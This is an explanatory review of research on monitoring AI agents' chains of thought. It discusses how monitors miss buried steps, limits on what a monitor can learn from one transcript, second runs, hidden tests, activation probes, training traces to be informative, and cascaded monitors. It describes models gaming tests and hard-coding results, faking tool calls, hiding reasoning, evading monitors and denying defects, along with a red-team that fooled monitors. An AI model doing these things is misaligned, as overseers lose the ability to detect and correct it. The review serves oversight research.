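In an experiment inside Anthropic, a METR researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concludes that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. This conclusion depends on models continuing to write down their plans candidly, and a person's notes are only roughly comparable to a model's reasoning.

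### What the absence of buried steps proves

None of these incidents is a clear case of a model burying a decisive step in its chain of thought. Where investigators describe the reasoning, the model mostly stated its misconduct openly. But a monitor that misses buried steps would find none even if they were common.

If investigators search 1,300 transcripts with a monitor that catches every buried step and find none, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.23% of similar transcripts contain one. If the monitor catches only 5% of buried steps, as one did when a misdeed was in the middle of a heavily padded transcript, they can rule out only rates above about 4.6%, or one transcript in 22, with the same confidence. Both figures assume a search for buried steps, but the search of the Hugging Face transcripts was for faked tool calls.

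Adding more monitors doesn't help much if they share the same blind spots. A case discovered without a monitor is a stronger check. The Hugging Face attack appears to be one, because Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. Investigators could then read traces that no monitor had selected for openness, and they found open reasoning. This is evidence against widespread hiding in those traces. But discovering cases this way favours conspicuous misconduct. An attack on another company attracts outside attention, while three hard-coded delivery charges might never do so.

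Good scores on safety tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because it is hard to tell whether a developer's training has simply taught its models to game the tests (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

### Developers' reports on their own models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish some evidence with their models, in system cards and safety reports. Davies and Bearman's review of these documents gives a mixed picture:

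- OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In some scenarios its traces were also less faithful than those of an earlier model.
- Anthropic's recent system cards consistently report some unfaithful reasoning, although its more powerful models do better. Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its chain of thought than Mythos Preview, with the most effective prompt.
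- Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, but described its reasoning as legible, informative and "free of spontaneous obfuscation".

Google DeepMind's finding is the most direct evidence on whether a model hides its reasoning unprompted, but it comes from the company's own tests. Faithfulness scores can't show whether models bury steps, because a trace that buries a step still states it truthfully.

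Anthropic argues from such evidence that its models are probably safe. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists among its limitations the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training.

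The three METR reviewers weren't confident that the methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also believed that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither.

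### What developers could publish

Korbak and colleagues urged developers in 2025 to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Davies and Bearman want them to publish measurements as well. They judged 21 kinds of disclosure by how informative, measurable and verifiable each is and how readily developers could adopt it, and chose five.

| Disclosure | What developers would provide |
|---|---|
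| Access and architecture | Raw, unsummarised traces and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders |
| Naturalness | An average legibility score from 0 to 4, given by a model whose ratings researchers have calibrated against people's |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests for unstated influences, text that doesn't reflect the underlying computation, and hidden codes |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitor, and any important differences between the tested monitor and the one in use |
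| Uplift | The monitor's performance with actions alone, reasoning alone and both together |

The uplift tests would include a scenario in which the reasoning is biased. In Davies and Bearman's audit, all three companies fully reported uplift and partly reported the other four. The companies' methods differ too much to compare closely, and outsiders can't reproduce most of the results without access to the traces.

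Davies and Bearman left out direct measures of how much training pressured the reasoning trace. Outsiders often can't verify these measures, and companies are reluctant to reveal how they train their models. Published scores could therefore show that a model's reasoning had become less informative without showing whether training was the cause. Publicity may also fail to prevent a decline, since OpenAI released Astra while acknowledging that it was harder to monitor.

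The proposal also might not reveal a problem with buried steps, because a developer could report a high catch rate from short transcripts as long as it noted how its test differed from normal use. Davies and Bearman considered measuring the coverage and verbosity of traces, which tied with naturalness on overall score, but they chose naturalness as the more direct measure of readability. They also set aside whether monitors read all relevant traffic. To judge the risk to the pricing agent's employer, an outsider would need catch rates and false-alarm rates for different transcript lengths and positions of the decisive step, and the share of sessions that the monitor reads in full.

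## What helps besides a more careful reading of the same text?

Reminders, repeated checks and ledgers help a monitor extract more information from a transcript, and instructing the agent to reason openly adds information if the agent complies. None of this helps much if the pricing agent's story about old contracts reads just as an honest agent's would. The monitor then needs other evidence, such as a second run, a test the agent hasn't seen or a reading of the agent's internal activity. Developers can also try to train agents to write more revealing traces.

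### The most that one transcript can reveal

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xin Xu of Carnegie Mellon University sets a limit on what any monitor can learn from a single transcript. The limit applies to balanced accuracy, which is the average of the catch rate and the share of innocent cases that the monitor approves. Guessing scores 50%. Let P₀ be the distribution of transcripts from clean runs and P₁ the distribution from runs with a violation. Then

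balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · TV(P₀, P₁)

TV is the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to the same set of transcripts. It is 0 if each transcript is equally likely in clean and violating runs, and 1 if no transcript could come from both.

In the proof, A is the set of transcripts that the monitor approves. The monitor approves a share P₀(A) of the clean transcripts and catches a share 1 − P₁(A) of the violations. The average of the two shares is ½ + ½ · [P₀(A) − P₁(A)]. The difference in brackets can't exceed TV, so the average can't exceed ½ + ½ · TV. A monitor reaches this limit by approving exactly those transcripts that are more likely in a clean run than in a violating one.

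Suppose the traces of cheating and honest agents differ only in how often they contain a story about old contracts, which appears in 60% of cheating traces and 30% of honest ones. The total variation distance (TV) between the two groups is then 0.3, which limits a monitor's accuracy to 65% when cheating and honest sessions are equally common. A monitor reaches this limit by flagging every trace that contains the story, which catches 60% of the cheating sessions and approves 70% of the honest ones. A more capable monitor can't do better with the same text.

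### Telling the monitor what to check

Xu then measured how far real monitors fall short of the limit, using leaks of personal data. A user asks an assistant for one of their own details, such as a delivery address, and the monitor must judge whether the reply gives another customer's data. If the leaked value comes from the same list of interchangeable values as the correct one, the transcript contains no evidence of the leak, and TV is 0. If it always comes from a list for a different detail, TV is 1, because the reply visibly contains the wrong kind of value, such as a blood type for a delivery address.

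Nine models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, scored about 50% when TV was 0, the best possible score in that case. When TV was 1, they averaged only 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. A 20-line program that checked whether the value was on the right list scored 100%. More capable models did not do noticeably better, though a test of nine models could only have detected a strong trend.

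Xu then added an instruction to the monitor's prompt to check whether the value was the right kind for the requested detail. The average across the seven models tested rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the shortfall. Most of the failure therefore came from the lack of an instruction about what to check. The ledgers that helped with long email transcripts may also have worked by specifying what to check.

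### Running it again

When TV is 0, no prompt can help, and the monitor needs more evidence. Xu supplied it by rerunning the same request with other customers' data changed. If the assistant's reply changes too, it depended on data that should have had no effect. Some monitors also had a rule to block the reply if the two values differed. The table shows average balanced accuracy on leaks that a monitor can't detect from a single transcript.

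| What the monitor has | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| An actual second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The user's true stored value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Monitors given one transcript and the rule had to predict the value from the second run, and reasoning harder about it was no substitute for actually doing the run. Their predictions matched the real value 1.2% of the time. When they were wrong, it was usually because they repeated the value they had just read.

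The mathematical limit also applies to chains of thought, because it holds for any text and any reader. The scores transfer less well, because the models are old, most of the exchanges are two lines long, and no agent was offering the monitor an excuse. Even a change of topic affected the scores. When Xu tested for sycophancy, where an assistant's verdict follows the user's opinion, monitors with a second run and the rule scored from 50% to 100%. Xu did not test deliberate underperformance and treats it only as an analogy.

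Even with a second run, some monitors do worse as sessions get longer. In Xu's tests, two of seven monitors lost up to 39 percentage points as sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, although they had both the second run and the rule. The other five held steady or improved. A program could reliably compare the two values at any length, but only if someone told it which values to compare.

That choice is difficult for agents, because two honest runs of the pricing agent would differ at nearly every step. Xu found a similar problem when the assistant reworded its replies between runs. Monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail, but only 1.4% of leaks in a passing remark. Monitors that looked for any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks in passing remarks, but also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic.

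The shop can avoid most of this by rerunning the software instead of the agent. The shop gives the three test orders new order numbers and changes nothing that should affect the charge. A genuine repair returns the same three charges, while a lookup table that recognises order numbers fails. The shop compares only one value for each order, and nothing the agent wrote in its trace can influence that value.

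### Evidence that the agent doesn't write

Each kind of outside evidence exposes something different when the trace is persuasive.

| Evidence | What it exposes in the pricing case | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Wrong charges on orders the agent hasn't seen | Harm that leaves the charges correct, such as a deleted file |
| A reference solution | Results that differ from the known answer | Misconduct on the way to a correct result |
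| An action log | The edit that adds the three values | The reason for an ambiguous action |
| The contract records | That the old contracts don't exist | A cheat that makes no factual claim |

Hidden tests produced the starkest contrast with a trace monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding model to pass the tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. Of the 768 programs the model then wrote, 663 passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and the trace monitor flagged only 9 of those 663. Some of the 663 may contain honest mistakes, which no trace would reveal as cheating but which developers would still want to know about.

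The check can be simple. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, models wrote answers up to three times as long as the word limit, while their reasoning was mainly about staying within it. A monitor can detect this by counting the words in the answer, without having to judge the reasoning.

A hidden test is more likely to catch a fault that appears often. If the pricing fault affects 10% of orders, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one wrong charge. If it affects 1%, that chance falls to 39%, and the shop needs about 300 orders to raise it to 95%. The shop can't tell from a failed test whether the agent cheated or simply failed at the task, so someone still has to look at the code or the trace.

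In the physics experiment, a reference solution mainly helped monitors find traces with a wrong result, and a false reference solution misled them. The shop therefore has to keep its evidence where the agent can't change it. Contract records aren't independent if the agent can edit them, and neither are action logs, since agents in the July 2026 incident faked some of their tool calls.

Action logs can't fully replace the reasoning trace. An edit that adds a lookup table is easy to see in a log, but the log doesn't record that the agent had given up finding the fault.

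### Reading activations

Pachocki and colleagues list activations, along with actions, as another source of evidence about what a model is doing. A probe reads activations while the agent works, so it doesn't rely on what the agent writes, and it takes little computation. *LEMON* (2026), a related method that reads attention patterns to detect false statements and successful attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, added less than 8% overhead to text generation. A text monitor can use several times as much computation as the agent's own turn.

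Length is still a problem for probes, because the overseer has to combine the scores for each of the pricing agent's 30,000 tokens into a single decision. Probes also need labelled examples of the behaviour they are meant to detect, which are hard to collect for buried steps because nobody has a large set of natural cases. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) adds that a probe may need retraining whenever the underlying model changes.

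Putting a probe on the monitor itself might help. If the monitor approves step 137 but a probe on its activations detects the cheat, the monitor's activations may have contained the information that its verdict failed to report. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) found what looks like strong evidence for this in *Opening LLM Judges*. They gave 50 open-weight judges pairs of answers in which the one that looked better was worse. The judges' verdicts matched people's 45.6% of the time, while probes on their activations did so 84.6% of the time.

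Surface features such as answer length explain much of that gap. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9% on this set, and a probe trained on the set's labels can learn that rule. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probes' score fell to 68.6%. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 50.7%, so the activations contained some information about quality that the verdicts didn't reflect. On two tasks in which judges scored one answer at a time against a list of criteria, probes had no advantage.

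Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims that are easy to run together:

- A probe can predict the right verdict from the activations.
- Changing the activations changes the judge's verdict.
- The judge used the information that the probe found.

They establish the first two and leave the third open. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) makes the same distinction. Its probes predict whether a judge will change its verdict when the two answers swap places, which the paper describes as "predictive signal but not causal use".

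In the pricing case, a monitor's activations encode much of what it has just read, including how many fixes the agent tried. If agents cheat more often after many failed fixes, a probe can learn to predict cheating from that count. The probe learns this link from its training labels, and the monitor itself may never have connected failed fixes with cheating. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the monitor detected cheating it didn't report.

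It is similarly unclear whether probes on the agent detect a hidden decision or are just an efficient way of reading the transcript. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, using four open-weight models that answered two-option questions without a chain of thought. Some prompts contained a hint, and a monitor with access to the model's internal state had to predict whether the hint had changed the answer.

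Oldfield and colleagues trained some monitors on a model's activations from when it produced its answer, and others on its activations as it processed an altered version of the transcript, for example with all the text packed into one message. They scored each monitor by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random case in which a hint changed the answer above a random case in which it didn't. Monitors trained on the original activations scored 0.96 to 0.98, and the best of the others scored at most 0.014 lower.

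Most of what these monitors detected could therefore be recovered from the text. The original computation helped more when rewording the question changed the model's behaviour, so it does seem to contain some information that the text doesn't. The experiment can't show how much that information would help over a 200-step task, where an agent has far more to conceal than one choice between two options.

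### Training traces to be informative

Outside evidence and probes take the agent's trace as it is. Anwar and colleagues tried to improve the trace by training the model to write reasoning from which a reader can predict its output. The quantity they increase is the conditional mutual information

I(O; Z | X)

where X is the prompt, Z the trace and O the output. It measures how much reading the trace reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output, beyond what the prompt already reveals.

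To estimate it, they have the model answer the same prompt x several times, which gives n pairs of a trace zᵢ and an output oᵢ. The reward for each pair is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) · Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where π is the probability the model gives to an output after a particular trace, and |oᵢ| is the output's length. The formula compares how likely the output is after its own trace with how likely it is on average after all n traces.

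Suppose the pricing agent makes four attempts and hard-codes the charges in one of them. If the trace for that attempt includes the plan to hard-code, the hard-coded program might have a probability of 0.8 after that trace and 0.05 after each of the other three. The average is 0.2375, and the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8/0.2375) = 1.21, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four attempts. If all four traces contain only "Output code", the program is equally likely after each of them, and the reward is zero. The training gives the best quarter of traces no extra credit for being better than the rest, which focuses it on the least informative traces.

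A model could raise this reward by inventing a code, for instance by writing about rounding whenever it is about to cheat. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how far the outputs that follow a given trace may drift from those of the model before this training. They measure the drift with the χ² divergence,

χ² = Σ (p − q)² / q

where q is an output's old probability after a certain trace and p is its new one. If a remark about rounding used to precede a cheat 10% of the time and now does so 20% of the time, the divergence is 0.11. At 30% it is 0.44, which exceeds the limit of 0.4 that the researchers set in two of their three main experiments.

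They tried the method on three models whose traces had become less informative in different ways. One was a 120-billion-parameter model that they had trained to reason briefly. On a set of hard science questions, the method recovered 56% of the loss in trace quality, as rated by another model, and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered 24% of the loss.

The other two models misbehaved. One was the coding model that had learned to evade its monitor, and the second had learned from synthetic documents to deny known product defects to customers and to reason less openly about doing so.

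| Model | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after | Catch rate before | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer-service model | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The share of the coding model's programs that were undetected cheats fell from 85% to 17%, while false alarms on the other programs rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the limit on drift, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheats, but false alarms averaged 20.1%.

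Much of the improvement came from the coding model behaving better rather than describing bad behaviour more openly. When given the retrained model's traces, the model from before the retraining wrote correct programs 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% after its own traces. The retrained model had shifted towards plans that led to honest code. That is welcome, but it makes it harder to judge how well the method reduces secrecy alone.

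The objective is less suited to the two problems that matter most in a long, plausible trace. A story about old contracts predicts the lookup table about as well as a confession does, so it can earn the same reward. The training can also lengthen the text around a decisive step. On questions of moral judgement, it increased the average trace of a smaller model that hadn't been degraded from 33 sentences to 61, while the proportion of passages that measurably affected the model's answer fell from 7.3% to 4.3%. On science questions, that proportion rose for the model trained to be brief, so the effect depends on the starting model.

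An earlier paper on the same approach, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, shows that mutual information between trace and output is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring, because the monitor must also extract the information and use it correctly.

### The risk of training on the trace

Any training that rewards the contents of a trace could teach a model to write for its graders. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from its production models, that put direct pressure on the reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions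 became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run without visible thoughts, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

Bakker and Anwar (2026) argue in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a summary of their own paper, that their objective avoids training against a monitor because it uses neither a monitor nor labels. It doesn't reward a trace for looking innocent or show the model what a particular monitor misses. They also checked whether the training gave models more control over their reasoning. After adjusting for length, they found that the brief-reasoning model followed 6.1% of instructions about its chain of thought before the training and 6.0% or 7.0% after, depending on the limit on drift.

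That is a small change on a narrow test. The researchers haven't shown that the gains persist through later training that rewards evasion, or that they apply to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents. A developer who adopts the method also gives up the simple rule of never rewarding anything in the trace, which is easier to follow and audit than a rule that allows some rewards.

Leaving the trace out of the reward doesn't fully protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training on outputs alone can still produce misleading traces. One reason is that a model's reasoning influences the output that follows it. If innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking output more likely, rewarding the output also reinforces that reasoning. A method for repairing traces is therefore more valuable, but developers would be wise to test it on copies of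 a model before using it on the one they release.

### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger monitor

Outside evidence also matters for how overseers spend money. They often save by having a cheap monitor read everything and pass doubtful cases to a stronger one.

Suppose an overseer has 10,000 sessions, 100 of which contain cheating. A cheap monitor costs 1 cent a session and a strong one costs 50 cents. The cheap monitor estimates the probability of cheating in each session, clears those below 20% and sends the rest to the strong monitor. It sends 900 innocent sessions and 70 that contain cheating. The strong monitor catches 95% of the cheating sessions it reads.

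| Arrangement | Sessions the strong monitor reads | Cost | Cheats caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong monitor reads everything | 10,000 | $5,000 | 95 |
| Cheap monitor first | 970 | $585 | About 67 |
| Cheap monitor first, perfect second monitor | 970 | $585 | 70 |
| Cheap monitor first, plus cleared sessions that fail a hidden test | 1,294 | $747 | About 89 |

The saving is large, but the other 30 cheats never reach the strong monitor. The pricing agent's session might be one of them, if the cheap monitor rates the story about old contracts as plausible and puts the chance of cheating at 3%. The strong monitor might have flagged the session if it had received it. Even a perfect second monitor would catch only about three more cheats. Lowering the threshold to 2% would send the session to the strong monitor, probably along with thousands of innocent ones.

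The arrangement works only if the cheap monitor expresses doubt when it should, and models often don't. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu gave monitors cases that nobody could have decided from the transcript and let them answer that they couldn't verify a case. They chose that answer 12.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B instead approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean replies.

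The last row of the table uses hidden test failures, a signal that doesn't depend on the cheap monitor's confidence. It assumes that the tests fail in 24 of the 30 cheating sessions that the monitor cleared and in 300 of the innocent ones, and it leaves out the cost of running them. Having the strong monitor read these sessions too costs an extra $162 and raises the catch rate from about 67% to 89%. A probe could serve the same purpose if it detects likely errors by the cheap monitor, whether or not that monitor registers them.

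A random audit catches fewer cheats but requires no test. Sending 5% of the cleared sessions to the strong monitor costs about $226 and catches between one and two of the 30 missed cheats on average. The chance of catching at least one is 77%, and one is enough to show that the cheap monitor is clearing, with high confidence, sessions it should have passed to the strong monitor.
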